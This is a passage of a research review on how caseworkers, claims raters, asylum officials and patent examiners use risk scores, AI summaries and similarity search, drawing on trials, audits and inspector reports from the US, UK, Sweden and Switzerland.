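The benefit of human discretion looks smaller when the period with the tool is compared with the period before it. By Fogliato and colleagues' count, staff investigated 68% of reports involving Black children and 59% of other reports before the tool arrived. With the tool, they investigated 62% and 53%, so the gap was nine points in both periods. They estimate that the gap would have been 15 points if the tool had decided alone. Cheng and colleagues found that the gap narrowed slightly after the tool arrived. On either account, human discretion mainly prevented the wider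 gap that the tool would have created by deciding alone, an arrangement the county never proposed.

The gap also doesn't measure how many decisions were wrong. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a higher rate of investigation for one group could be justified if more children in that group were at risk. We would need to know what happened to the children to tell whether the workers' decisions were better.

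### A trial that followed children to hospital

*Better Together* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) tested whether showing caseworkers a risk score affected harm serious enough to bring a child to hospital. The randomised trial covered 4,681 children in a large Colorado county between November 2020 and March 2022. On weekday mornings, teams of about five caseworkers met to decide which reports to investigate. For a random half of households, the team could see a score from 1 to 20. A household stayed in the same group if someone reported it again, so teams could not see scores for control families at any point in the trial, apart from a few whose household changed.

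The score predicted foster-care placement within two years, mostly from the family's history with child protection, and didn't factor in the current report. A team heard the allegation read out, looked at the score, and then discussed the case until everyone agreed. Workers didn't have to use the score, but they wrote it down in at least 73% of the cases where they could.

Children whose score was available had 21% fewer hospital visits for injuries, or about 0.13 per child instead of 0.17. The 21% comes from the February 2026 revision of Grimon and Mills' paper and replaces the 29% in their January 2025 draft. The difference narrowly misses the usual 5% significance level (*p* = 0.068), and the data are compatible with anything from a 43% fall to a 2% rise.

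An index combining six kinds of hospital visit that can indicate maltreatment, including injuries, fell by 0.05 standard deviations (*p* = 0.046). Grimon and Mills had chosen the six measures in advance but not how to combine them. All six fell, so a real benefit is more likely than not, but its size is very uncertain.

The teams achieved this by changing which families they picked among those with similar scores. They investigated about 30% of the reports with or without the score and, more surprisingly, didn't shift their investigations towards families with high scores. The children they left alone later suffered less harm than the children left alone when teams didn't have the score. Investigators found injuries in about 11% of the children the teams chose to investigate, compared with 6% in the control group.

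Grimon and Mills think the score helped, even though caseworkers didn't follow it, by directing their attention. It summed up the family's past, which otherwise takes time to piece together, so the team could ask what was new. The meeting notes give some support for this explanation. With the score available, teams were about four percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and about four points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" and "immediate". The benefits were also concentrated in difficult cases, such as those with uncertain language in the notes.

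These changes in wording are small, and Grimon and Mills can't rule out that seeing any number would have reminded teams to think about the family's history. If so, a plain one-page summary might have worked just as well, but the trial didn't test one.

Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial with 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score arranged more foster care and services for the children at highest predicted risk and changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, though this may be partly because children placed in foster care no longer lived in the homes that might have been reported.

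Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large western county whose software could display the score in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. When teams saw the score, they investigated slightly fewer low-risk families but treated high-risk families no differently, and they gradually returned towards their old habits. The score therefore made a difference at the high-risk end of the scale in Northampton, at the low-risk end in the western county, and at neither end in the hospital trial. An agency would be unwise to assume it knows in advance how its staff will respond.

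### What caseworkers say about the score

In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed word-for-word transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. For some reports, the team could see a score from 1 to 20, which again predicted foster care from past records. Teams discussed a report for about 12 minutes on average and looked at the score only after they had formed a view.

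Scores in the middle of the scale had little influence. One caseworker called a 12 "a very neutral number", and another found such scores useless because the team had to decide yes or no. The screen also showed the chance of foster care at each score, but the teams never discussed it.

Ignoring the middle scores may have been sensible. For the similar tool used in the hospital trial, the predicted chance of foster care was under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a 15 and 48% for a 20. Most of the difference in risk is among the very highest scores, so a caseworker who pays attention only to the extremes misses less information than you would expect from an evenly spaced scale of 1 to 20.

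More worryingly, teams looked for faults in the tool only when the score didn't match their view. They argued that it gave too much weight to old events or to particular factors such as alcohol, or that it didn't account for the circumstances. Some of these objections were right, since the score did leave out the current report. But some caseworkers also talked as if it included the parents' criminal records, which it didn't.

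If a team raises objections to a risk score only when the score contradicts its first impression, it will nearly always keep that impression, so even good objections are a poor check. This is a form of selective adherence in which the team's existing belief is one it has only just formed.

Eiermann and colleagues found only two reports in which a high score changed the decision, one alleging physical abuse (score 16) and one alleging sexual abuse (score 20). In both, the team had planned to take no action but became more cautious. Overall, decisions showed no association with scores, but the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one. The caseworkers were also new to the tool and knew that researchers were recording them, and some admitted that they hadn't read the training material.

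The order of events may explain how scores could have reduced injuries in the hospital trial even if they rarely change anyone's mind. In that trial, the team saw the score before its discussion, when it could still affect what people asked about. In Douglas County, the team saw it at the end, when it could do little except confirm the decision or start an argument. Neither study varied the order, so this is a guess, but an agency could test it cheaply.

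### Swedish caseworkers against the algorithm

The hospital trial compared caseworkers who had a score with caseworkers who had none. It did not test whether caseworkers improve on the score. The law did not allow the algorithm alone to decide any family's case, so Grimon and Mills estimated what would have happened if it had decided alone. They assumed that the county would investigate the 30% of children with the highest scores, and that children who would not have been investigated under this rule would have come to no extra harm. Under these generous assumptions, teams with the score still did slightly better than the algorithm unless investigations had implausibly large benefits, but the difference could be due to chance.

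*Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) directly compares caseworkers at the Swedish Public Employment Service with the service's algorithm, using data from 2022. The algorithm predicts each jobseeker's chance of finding work. It recommends a support programme, such as coaching or training, for those with the poorest chances and independent job search for the rest. A caseworker then meets the jobseeker remotely and can depart from the recommendation. Jobseekers pick a time slot without knowing whom they will meet, so caseworkers get similar mixes of clients and their results can be compared.

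The comparison is limited because nobody can observe how a person who went on a programme would have done without it. Rambjer therefore looks at the people left to search for work alone. If a caseworker and the algorithm each leave 600 out of 1,000 people to search alone, and more of the algorithm's 600 find work, the algorithm has done better at reserving the programmes for people who need them. This holds whether or not the programmes help.

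The caseworkers' departures from the algorithm lowered employment among people searching alone by 1.3 percentage points, to roughly 58% instead of 59%. Only one caseworker in five beat the algorithm on this measure. The other measure was total employment, which shows whether programmes went to the people who would gain most from them. Clients of caseworkers who departed from the algorithm more often were also less likely to find work by this measure.

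Poor judgement of clients' prospects doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. Caseworkers had to record a reason for some departures, and when that reason was the client's good prospects, those clients did better than a random selection would have. The caseworkers evidently knew something about who would find work, so they probably had other aims in many of their departures.

One such aim may have been balance between groups. The algorithm recommended programmes for immigrants more often than their prospects justified, and caseworkers offset this by sending more Swedish natives to programmes. As a result, employment fell among natives and stayed the same among immigrants. That narrowing this gap helped neither group find work is a good reason not to treat the narrower racial gap in Allegheny County as a benefit in itself.

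### A prediction that moved effort the wrong way

A prediction can also change how much work officials put into a case, even when it doesn't change the formal decision. *Algorithms, Incentives, and Effort Adjustment* (Arni and Körtner, 2026) analysed an experiment with 86 caseworkers and 3,183 jobseekers in employment offices in the Swiss canton of Fribourg in 2013 and 2014. After the first meeting with each jobseeker, the caseworker estimated how long that person would be unemployed. The caseworker then saw an algorithm's prediction for a random half of the jobseekers.

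The canton wanted caseworkers to give more help to people at risk of long unemployment. In the simplest model of how this should work, a caseworker who expects *b* days and sees a prediction of *p* days ends up expecting

λ*b* + (1 − λ)*p*

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the weight that the caseworker gives to their own estimate. With *b* = 200, *p* = 80 and λ = 0.75, the new expectation is 170 days. The person now looks like a slightly easier case and should get slightly less attention.

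Caseworkers did the opposite, becoming more likely to arrange a second meeting within a month when the algorithm predicted 90 days or less of unemployment. These jobseekers, who already looked likely to find work soon, left unemployment even faster. Those predicted to be unemployed for a long time got no comparable increase in meetings.

The prediction was also nearly worthless. It explained less than 1% of the variation in how long people were unemployed, while the caseworkers' own estimates explained 3.3%. The right λ was therefore close to 1, and caseworkers seem to have more or less known this. When they gave new estimates about three months later, those who had seen the prediction had moved only a little more than the others. (Both estimates exist for just 37% of the jobseekers, and by then caseworkers had learned a lot from the case itself.)

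Arni and Körtner point to supervision to explain why caseworkers acted on predictions that barely changed their minds. Supervisors monitored how long jobseekers stayed unemployed and discussed cases with caseworkers. Without a prediction, a caseworker can blame a long spell of unemployment on a difficult client, but after a prediction of 80 days, the same spell looks like the caseworker's fault. The safest response is to work harder on cases where the prediction is a demanding but achievable target.

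Caseworkers who saw no prediction did not hold more meetings with people they expected to find work quickly, which counts against the simpler explanation that caseworkers prefer easy clients. Blame fits the results well, but its role remains an interpretation because the experiment didn't vary what supervisors could see. A similar concern about blame could explain the hint of overreliance on wrong flags in Allegheny County, where workers had to justify any override to a supervisor.

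### When does discretion help?

The most obvious reason a caseworker might outperform a risk score is that the caseworker has information the score lacks. Child-protection workers hear the allegation, which the two Colorado scores left out. If a caller describes a fresh injury in a family with no history, the score will be low and the team has good reason to disregard it. Grimon and Mills suggest that leaving the allegation out of the model may even have helped, because workers knew exactly what information they had to add.

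Having information that the algorithm lacks isn't enough for caseworkers to improve on it. The Swedish caseworkers also had a conversation that the algorithm had little data on, but departing from its recommendations still made the results worse. Perhaps they learned little from the conversation that was relevant to employment, or they gave too much weight to what they learned.

Discretion is also more useful when the score predicts something other than what the decision is meant to achieve. Suppose one jobseeker has a 20% chance of finding work alone and 25% with a programme, while another has a 50% chance alone and 65% with it. Ranking by risk puts the first jobseeker ahead, but the programme raises the second's chance by three times as much. In child protection, 30% of the children with the highest score in the hospital trial had been through an investigation in the previous year, so another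 visit might have achieved little. A caseworker can consider how much a visit would help, which a ranking by risk doesn't include. By contrast, if a tax office only wants to recover as much unpaid tax as possible and has a good estimate of what each audit would recover, an auditor can improve on the ranking only by knowing something that the estimate leaves out.

Rambjer chose the Swedish service partly because its algorithm predicted risk, while its managers also wanted the largest gains in employment. This mismatch gave caseworkers the chance to give up some of one aim for more of the other, but on average they did worse on both.

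The caseworkers may have had no way of learning from their mistakes. In the Swedish system, jobseekers meet whichever caseworker is available, and other people run the programmes, so a caseworker who wrongly keeps someone off a programme will probably never find out. Child-protection teams get somewhat more feedback because families come back. Children in the hospital trial appeared in an average of 2.2 reports each during the trial. But the teams couldn't see medical records, so they might not hear about it if they decided not to intervene and the child later went to an emergency room.

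None of these studies varied the feedback that caseworkers received, so the importance of feedback is a plausible but untested inference. The Fribourg case also suggests that the kind of feedback matters. Caseworkers there knew that their supervisors were tracking outcomes, and if Arni and Körtner are right, this is why the caseworkers spent their extra effort on the people who needed it least.

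## What do officials miss when software extracts or summarises the file?

Caseworkers in Allegheny County could check a risk score that looked wrong by opening the family's records. An extraction tool is meant to save reviewers from reading the records, so they have much less reason to open them. Its summary can contain something false or leave something out. Inspectors at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) found faults on nearly half of the summary sheets they examined, and some raters appear to have relied on sheets with evidence missing. The British government tested AI summaries of asylum interviews, but it removed the faulty ones before any caseworker saw them.

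### Why an omission is harder to catch

A reviewer who doubts the £940 listed as Dana Price's income can check it against her bank statement.

Suppose instead that the tool had got her income right but left out a £200 receipt for cleaning supplies, a business expense that should count in her favour. Every line on the screen would be true, and the reviewer could check each one against the documents without finding the receipt.

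Checking a summary for omissions can cancel the time it saves. Suppose the whole file takes 60 minutes to read, the summary takes five, and checking each of its ten statements takes one. A reviewer who reads the summary and checks every statement finishes in 15 minutes, saving 45. A reviewer who wants to be sure that nothing is missing has to read the file as well, which takes 65 minutes in total, five more than without the tool.

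An experienced reviewer may notice some omissions. For example, if the medication box on a form is blank, they may wonder why a patient with high blood pressure takes none. The dangerous omissions are those that leave a summary looking complete. Linking each statement to its source passage makes false statements quicker to check, but it doesn't reveal passages the tool missed.

### Blood pressure readings at Veterans Affairs

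VA pays monthly compensation to veterans with disabilities caused by their service, and rates each condition from 0 to 100% in steps of ten. In December 2021 it began automating part of the work on claims from veterans who said their high blood pressure had got worse. Software searched treatment records for blood pressure readings and medication, then compiled them into a summary sheet for the rater, the claims processor who decided the claim. A note on the sheet warned that the software did not check every source and that the rater still had to review all the evidence.

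VA's Office of Inspector General (OIG) examined 60 of the project's first 183 claims and found duplicate, incorrect or missing evidence in 28 of the sheets (*Improvements Needed for VBA's Claims Automation Project*, 2023). The faults affected 11 of the 30 sheets in an early sample and 17 of the 30 in a later one. That rise could be chance, but the later sample shows no sign of improvement, even though managers had encouraged the inspectors to look at later claims because the software had changed.

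Some of the false entries were easy to spot. One sheet had a blood pressure reading dated 1 January 1902, more than half a century before the veteran was born. The same sheet presented oxygen levels as blood pressure.

The missing evidence was less obvious. The software left out some readings and prescriptions, and it could not search the viewer that holds records from the Department of Defense and private doctors. As with Dana's loan, a number can also be right while the fact that explains it is missing. A reading taken in an emergency room may be high only because the patient was in distress, and the sheet didn't show where the reading came from.

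In one case the omission seems to have changed the decision. A rater has to find the veteran's "predominant" (most common or prevailing) blood pressure. The sheet showed two readings, only one of them high enough for a higher rating. It left out a third reading from the same day, found in the treatment records, that was also too low. The readings on the sheet were evenly split, but all three together were two to one against an increase. The rater raised the rating, apparently using only the sheet.

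That mistake was in the veteran's favour, so they had no reason to appeal. An agency that learns about omissions only through appeals will almost never hear about those that don't cost claimants money.

### Faulty sheets and wrong decisions

The inspectors found inaccurate decisions on 16 of the 60 claims, or 27%. They attributed these errors mainly to confusing guidance rather than to the faulty sheets.

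In December 2021 a project manager emailed staff that one blood pressure reading could be enough to decide a claim if it was consistent with the other evidence and nothing suggested that the patient had been in distress. VA's manual required three readings at a disability examination. One rater denied an increase based on a single reading, when the rater should have sent the veteran for an examination. This can happen even when the sheet is accurate. After VA settled on three readings in January 2023, its national quality staff reviewed 35 automated cases that raters had decided on one reading and found that 27 needed correcting.

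A faulty sheet also did not always lead to a wrong decision. Even if all 16 wrong decisions came from claims with faulty sheets, the inspectors found no error in the decisions on the other 12 claims with faulty sheets. Either the raters noticed the faults or the faults made no difference to the rating. The number of faulty sheets rose from 11 to 17 between the two samples, but each sample had eight wrong decisions.

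The sheets may still have contributed to the errors, though. The inspectors counted raters' failure to resolve inconsistent or inaccurate readings from the sheets among the decision errors. The guidance may also have made omissions more harmful, since a rater who believes that one reading is enough has little reason to look for a second. Raters told the inspectors there was a risk of deciding from the sheet alone, despite the warning on it.

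The review had no comparison group of similar claims decided without a sheet, so it cannot show whether 27% was worse than usual.

VA's lawyers reasoned that relying on one reading carried little risk because the rater had to review all the evidence meticulously, whatever was on the sheet. The safety of the process therefore depended on the work that the project was supposed to reduce. The inspectors concluded that the sheet did not lighten the rater's burden of reviewing the evidence by hand.

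### The quality checkers missed the faults as well

VA ran its own check of the summary sheets for 167 of the 183 claims and reported 100% accuracy, even for sheets on which the inspectors had found faults. A contractor later examined 37 sheets and found errors on every one.

The samples differed, and the reviewers probably applied different standards, but results of 0%, 47% and 100% from the same project mean that a reported error rate for summaries is hard to interpret unless you know how thoroughly the checkers looked. Managers couldn't explain why their own staff had found nothing, but suggested that those staff lacked expertise in automation. The staff missed the faults even though checking the sheets was their whole task, so a rater who also has to decide the claim may well miss them too.

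VA's normal quality reviews had covered only three of the 183 decisions and found no errors. If 27% of decisions were wrong, three picked at random would all be right about 39% of the time (0.733³), so the lack of errors was not reassuring.

The time saved was also unclear. VA reported that these claims took 25.1 days with automation, compared with 61.3 days by the traditional route. But VA had also given hypertension claims high priority, which would have sped them up even without the software.

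VA OIG lists all four of its recommendations as closed and implemented. The recommendation on clearer guidance closed in November 2024, and the one on quality assurance closed in September 2025. The last two, on improving the accuracy of the sheets and measuring time savings properly, closed on 17 December 2025. Closure means that the inspectors were satisfied with VA's progress, but it doesn't provide a new error rate. A fresh sample of 60 claims would show far better whether the sheets are now complete.

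### From one condition to most claims

By the time those recommendations closed, the project had expanded well beyond blood pressure. VA now calls the tool Automated Decision Support. It was handling about 50,000 decisions a month by April 2026, and VA plans to use it on 90% of claims by the end of 2027, according to *As Veterans Affairs expands automation, it commits more errors on veterans' claims*, an investigation by the Arizona State University newsroom The Beam, published by KSL.

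As well as summarising the file, the tool checks whether it contains enough evidence before a rater sees it, and orders a medical examination if it doesn't. A rater who receives a file marked as ready therefore has to question both whether the summary is complete and whether the veteran should have had an examination first.

VA officials have described the rater's job in ways that are hard to reconcile. At a House hearing in April 2026, Margarita Devlin, a senior benefits official, said that employees' screens show them that each requirement "has been satisfied". Her colleague Sandra Flint said that if data seemed to be missing, the decision-maker could go and find it (Government Executive's *AI is helping VA speed up claims processing* (2026)). But if the screen shows every requirement as satisfied, the rater has no hint of what to look for. The trade outlet MeriTalk quotes Devlin as saying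 that staff have all the information in front of them without looking through thousands of pages. Raters who don't look through those pages will seldom find out what the tool left out.

VA's search software raises a milder form of the same problem, because it takes staff to the original passages and they don't have to trust a paraphrase. MeriTalk reported, in an article about VA's work with the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton, that the software cuts a claim to ten pages of documents on average. Someone who reads only those pages can't tell whether they are the right ones.

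At another House hearing, on 13 July 2026, VA's Robert Orifici said that a trained employee decides every disability claim. According to FedScoop's *VA’s AI use to fix disability claims backlog sparks concerns*, Representative Nikki Budzinski, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, replied that the tools often produce incorrect information and that examiners feel like unpaid software testers. She was relaying staff complaints, so her account does not establish how common the errors are. She also said that VA had lost 2,700 claims examiners since January 2025 and punished employees who missed production targets. Examiners under that pressure have a strong reason not to reread a file.

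At the same hearing, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned in *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026) that the opacity of generative AI could make it harder for users, and even VA, to detect errors. The warning concerns where VA is heading rather than the hypertension tool, which ran on search rules that an engineer can inspect to see why it missed a record.

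### Are errors at VA rising because of the tool?

The Beam's reporters found that VA counted about 66,000 evidence-gathering errors in fiscal year 2021, just before the tool arrived, and more than 329,000 in 2026. VA denies that the tool caused the increase. Its press secretary said reviewers were finding more errors because the number of denials going to higher-level review, a form of appeal, had quadrupled.

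More appeals could explain most of a fivefold rise, but they alone don't explain why reviewers sent back 35% of the decisions they reviewed in 2026, compared with 23% in 2021. A higher rate means that decisions got worse or that veterans became better at choosing which ones to contest. Even if decisions did get worse, automation isn't the only possible cause, because a 2022 law brought in many new and complicated claims. VA's figures don't separate human errors from automated ones.

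Individual cases are more direct evidence that the tool omits information. In a 2025 case, an appeals board found "significant discrepancies" between the automated summary and the service records of a veteran whose asthma claim VA had denied without an examination. Staff at three regional offices told the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, that the tool frequently missed details. These reports don't show how often the tool omits information, but VA could estimate that by comparing conditions the tool covers with those it doesn't, before and after each expansion.

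VA's headline accuracy measure was about 94% in spring 2026, which Devlin called the highest in two years. That measure counts each medical condition separately, and accuracy for whole claims was 83.31%. The two figures are consistent, because if errors are independent, a claim with three conditions has a 0.94³, or about 83%, chance of being entirely right. The lower figure is the relevant one for a veteran waiting for a decision, because it is the chance that the whole decision is right.

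Since 2020, VA software has granted certain death benefits to veterans' survivors without a human reviewer, and passed any claim it couldn't grant to staff. (Orifici was talking about disability claims, so this doesn't contradict him.) VA OIG's *Review of Automated Decisions for Veterans’ Service-Connected Death Claims* (2026) found that nearly all of about 8,100 automated grants had legal or procedural deficiencies in the decision or the letter, including incomplete summaries of the evidence. The evidence still supported most of the grants, and the inspectors estimated that at least 2% led to improper payments.

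In one of the wrong grants, the software treated a death from pulmonary hypertension as a death from ordinary hypertension, a different condition, according to the public radio station WFDD (2026). Anyone comparing the decision with the death certificate could have caught the error. The incomplete summaries are more revealing, because a checker could complete VA's checklist for automated claims without looking for missing evidence. That checklist focused on whether the software had extracted data wrongly, broken its rules or reached the wrong decision, while the checklist for claims decided by staff included a question about whether the summary of evidence was complete.

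### The asylum pilots

Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, has tested two language-model tools on asylum claims. One summarises the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can run to 50 pages or more. The other answers caseworkers' questions about conditions in the claimant's country by finding and summarising official policy notes. Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) gives the results:

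| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Dates (2024) | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each round | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

The 23 minutes saved was 32% of the review time, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. Caseworkers logged the information themselves, and the Home Office chose the offices based on availability, so both savings are rough estimates.

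It isn't clear how caseworkers saved the 23 minutes, because the logs recorded time but not how much of the transcript they read. They may have read all of it, only faster, because the summary had already given them the outline of the claim. That would be a real gain in efficiency, and it fits with several caseworkers describing the summary as a refresher. But they may instead have read less of the transcript, which would expose claimants to the effects of anything the summary left out.

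### Did the summaries leave decision quality unchanged?

The Home Office concluded that the summary tool did not affect the quality of decisions, but the pilot was a weak test of this. Technical specialists read every summary before it went to a caseworker and withdrew the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Staff handled the cases with withdrawn summaries in the usual way.

This was a sensible way to protect real claimants, but it meant that caseworkers hardly ever faced the situation that matters most, a summary with something important missing. With 90 faulty summaries in every 1,000 in everyday use, for example, human review would be a good safeguard if caseworkers caught 80 and a poor one if they caught ten, but the pilot would have produced the same result in either case.

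VA's experience with its own checkers suggests that some faulty summaries may have slipped past the specialists. The quality check was too small to show much. Staff reviewed a sample of decisions and found that a similar proportion passed in each group, but the evaluation doesn't give the sample size. Even if they had checked all 429 logged cases and 10% had failed in each group, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by about seven percentage points either way, so staff could easily have missed a rise in bad decisions from 10% to 15%. The real sample was presumably smaller, which would make the uncertainty larger.

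The evaluation also reports that none of the reasons for failed decisions related to the tool. That is mildly reassuring, but a checker can link a bad decision to an omission only by comparing the summary with the transcript.

The Home Office assessed overreliance by interviewing 11 caseworkers, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. But caseworkers can't report that a fact was missing from the summary if they never learned that it was. The food-assistance caseworkers in California were poor judges of their chatbot's accuracy, even though they had the whole question in front of them.

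Of the first 60 users, 26 answered a survey. Of these, 77% said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42% thought it gave the right amount of information, and 23% were not fully confident in it. To keep the pilot simple, the designers had left out references showing where in the transcript each point came from. Some interviewees said this was why they had saved little time.

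The policy-search pilot has a similar weakness. Users said the tool gave sufficient information and references for 82% of their queries. But a caseworker who asks about the treatment of a religious minority and gets two relevant paragraphs may be satisfied without knowing that a third describes an exception. Caseworkers are supposed to open the full policy note, and only those who did could judge whether the answer was sufficient.

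### The summary tool in live use

Both tools are now in use. The policy search tool was rolled out to all asylum decision-makers from July 2025, according to *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing by Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools. On 20 April 2026, the Home Office minister told Parliament in a written answer that the summary tool was not yet in use (Norris (2026), in *Asylum*). In an answer dated 28 April, Norris said it was.

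Norris gave the second answer when asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. He said that decision-makers must read all the evidence and that quality checks assess whether they considered every document, but he did not describe any check before use like the one in the pilot. A caseworker can consider a document, in the sense of opening it and listing it in the decision, and still miss the sentence that the summary left out.

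The Home Office checked 203 live summaries and 45 of them (22%) failed, according to *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026). If the 203 were a random sample, the true failure rate would probably be between 16% and 28%, well above the pilot's 9%. Open Rights Group also found a higher error rate than in the pilot, and calculated that specialists had checked only 0.3% of the summaries produced between April and July.

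The Home Office has not published its marking form, so a failed summary might have omitted a detail about persecution or only given a wrong date that makes no difference. The checkers may also have been stricter than those in the pilot. But unless the new standard is very different, caseworkers now regularly receive faulty summaries that nobody has filtered out.

The extent of the harm depends on whether caseworkers read the transcript. Illingworth describes the summary as what the decision-maker actually reads, while the Home Office says the tools cannot be used in isolation. Neither has offered data on how much of the transcript caseworkers read once they have a summary.

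An outside inspection might settle what caseworkers miss. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), the inspector of borders and immigration asked Open Rights Group for more information while drawing up next year's inspection topics, but had not said whether they would include the asylum tools. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations. To improve on the pilot, these would have to include the faulty summaries and count how many of the faults caseworkers find.

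## How do the tools affect patent examiners and other specialist regulators?

An asylum caseworker who suspects that a summary left something out can check the transcript. A patent examiner's task is harder because the document that should decide the case often isn't in the file. The examiner has to find it among millions of others, and nothing on the screen shows when a search tool has missed it.

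The US patent office has required AI search since October 2025. Auditors reported earlier that year that the office had not measured whether the tool helped examiners find better evidence. An experiment with volunteers suggests that such tools favour documents worded like the application, and that finding the document that matters takes expertise. For regulators of securities, medicines and banks, there is some evidence on the quality of AI summaries but almost none on the judgement of the people who read them.

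### The document that defeats a claim

A patent application describes the invention and lists *claims*, which define what the patent would stop other people from making or selling. The examiner compares each claim with the *prior art*, meaning earlier patents, articles and other public information. A claim fails if earlier work would have made it obvious to someone skilled in the field. It also fails, for lack of novelty, if a single earlier document describes everything in it. If the examiner misses that document, the applicant may get exclusive rights for up to 20 years.

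Examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) have about 20 hours per application on average, and searching can take about half of that, according to *Patent Office Should Strengthen Its Efforts*, a 2025 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). In most of GAO's six focus groups, examiners said they often don't complete a thorough search because they run out of time.

Examiners also risk little by stopping early. A supervisor has to check at least eight of an examiner's decisions a year. An examiner who makes the average 140 decisions could have a clear error in all eight and still pass on quality, because the office divides the eight errors by all 140 decisions. That gives an error rate of 5.7%, below the 6.49% limit.

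In a traditional search, the examiner types a combination of keywords, looks at how many documents come back, and broadens or narrows the query over many attempts. *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback* (2026) draws on 38,397 search reports from the Japan Patent Office, which contain 425,405 query lines, or about 11 per report. While refining queries, the examiner learns the field's vocabulary, including words the applicant never used.

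### How similarity search ranks documents

Examiners have had the USPTO's Similarity Search, or SimSearch, since September 2022. According to the USPTO, it instead builds a query from the text of the application and returns a ranked list. The office trained its models on the text of published patents, their classifications, the documents they cite and human ratings of similarity (USPTO, 2022). Tools of this kind typically turn each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts on related subjects, and then rank documents by how close their numbers are to the application's.

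Counting shared words, a much cruder method, is enough to show how wording affects the ranking. Suppose someone applies for a patent on a bicycle lock that sounds an alarm when it vibrates, and an earlier patent describes the same lock. The applicant could use plain key words (bicycle, lock, vibration, alarm) or less common ones (conveyance, lock, motion, siren).

| Earlier patent | Its key words | Shared with plain wording | Shared with unusual wording |
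|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle lock with alarm (decisive) | bicycle, lock, vibration, alarm | 4 | 1 |
| Bicycle lock with cable | bicycle, lock, cable, key | 2 | 1 |
| Conveyor belt with sensor | conveyance, motion, belt, sensor | 0 | 2 |

The invention is the same, but the decisive patent has dropped from first place to joint last, below one for a conveyor belt. An examiner with only three documents would read them all and still find it. But if 500 patents in a large collection share two words with the application, the decisive one ranks below all of them, and few examiners will read that far.

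Unusual wording is less likely to mislead modern models because they learn that words such as "siren" and "alarm" have similar meanings. Suppose the model gives 0.8 of a point for that pair, 0.7 for "motion" and "vibration", and 0.4 for "conveyance" and "bicycle". The decisive patent then scores 1 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.4 = 2.9 and ranks first again. A weaker model that gave only 0.2 for each pair would score it at 1.6, still below the conveyor belt patent. Unusual wording therefore helps an applicant only to the extent that the model misses these similarities, which is most likely in new fields where the vocabulary hasn't settled.

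Keyword searches can also miss patents that use different words, and *FullRecall* (2025) describes this mismatch as a continuing obstacle. But the examiner chooses the keywords, and one who types "bicycle", "lock" and "alarm" will find the old patent whatever terms the new application uses. When the software builds the query from the application, the wording comes from the applicant, who has the most to gain from a bad search.

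SimSearch partly remedies this by letting examiners emphasise particular sentences, words or classification codes, but they have to know which sentence describes the real invention.

### Do applicants do this on purpose?

Examiners think that some applicants make their inventions hard to recognise. In a USPTO survey that GAO cites, they described initial claims so broad that they obscure the invention, followed by heavy amendments after the first rejection. The office gives examiners much less credit for work on these later rounds. A first decision earns 1.25 "counts" towards an examiner's output target, and later steps earn at most 0.5. One examiner said four hours isn't enough to re-examine a completely rewritten set of claims.

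USPTO officials offer a more innocent explanation, that applicants don't want to spend much on drafting until they know whether the invention will sell. Each explanation could be true of some applicants. Neither GAO's focus groups nor the surveys show how often applicants word an application specifically to defeat the search software.

A similarity search on the first version of the claims may be a search for the wrong thing. But an examiner can run SimSearch again on the amended text and get new results in seconds. With four hours left, the tool may be most useful for this second search.

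Since October 2025, a USPTO pilot programme has given some applicants the results of an automated search before examination, as a ranked list of up to ten documents. This is meant to save everyone time by letting applicants narrow or abandon weak claims early. The list also shows applicants whether the search found the most damaging document they know of. A firm with many applications could in principle learn which wording keeps such documents off the list.

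That risk is small for now, because few applicants have joined. By 16 April 2026 the office had received 169 requests for the programme's 3,200 places and granted 76, according to IPWatchdog's *The USPTO’s AI Agenda* (2026). One attorney who took part said that three of the ten documents were barely relevant and the other seven were useless. If that is typical, applicants who want to hide something have little reason to take part.

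### An experiment with incomplete input

In *Machine Learning and Human Capital Complementarities* (2020), Prithwiraj Choudhury, Evan Starr and Rajshree Agarwal tested what happens when the text of a patent application doesn't lead to the right document. They call this "input incompleteness". An applicant can cause it by deliberately leaving out words that would lead to that document.

Volunteers searched for prior art that would defeat the claims of a single patent. The researchers randomly gave some of them a machine-learning search tool and others an older keyword tool. They also gave some volunteers guidance from an expert, to compare people with relevant domain knowledge to people without it.

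The machine-learning tool favoured documents whose text resembled the claims, and finding the most relevant prior art took domain expertise. In the bicycle example, an expert reads "siren on a conveyance", realises that this is a bike alarm, and searches for that term. More searching with the applicant's own words wouldn't supply it. Skills suited to the particular generation of search technology also helped people use the tool well.

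The experiment is good evidence for this mechanism because the researchers assigned both the tool and the guidance at random. It is much weaker evidence of how large the effect would be at a patent office. The experiment used only one patent, so the results depend on how much its wording happened to differ from that of the decisive documents. A plainly worded patent could have made the machine-learning tool look excellent. The volunteers also had no production targets and hadn't spent years reading patents in one field.

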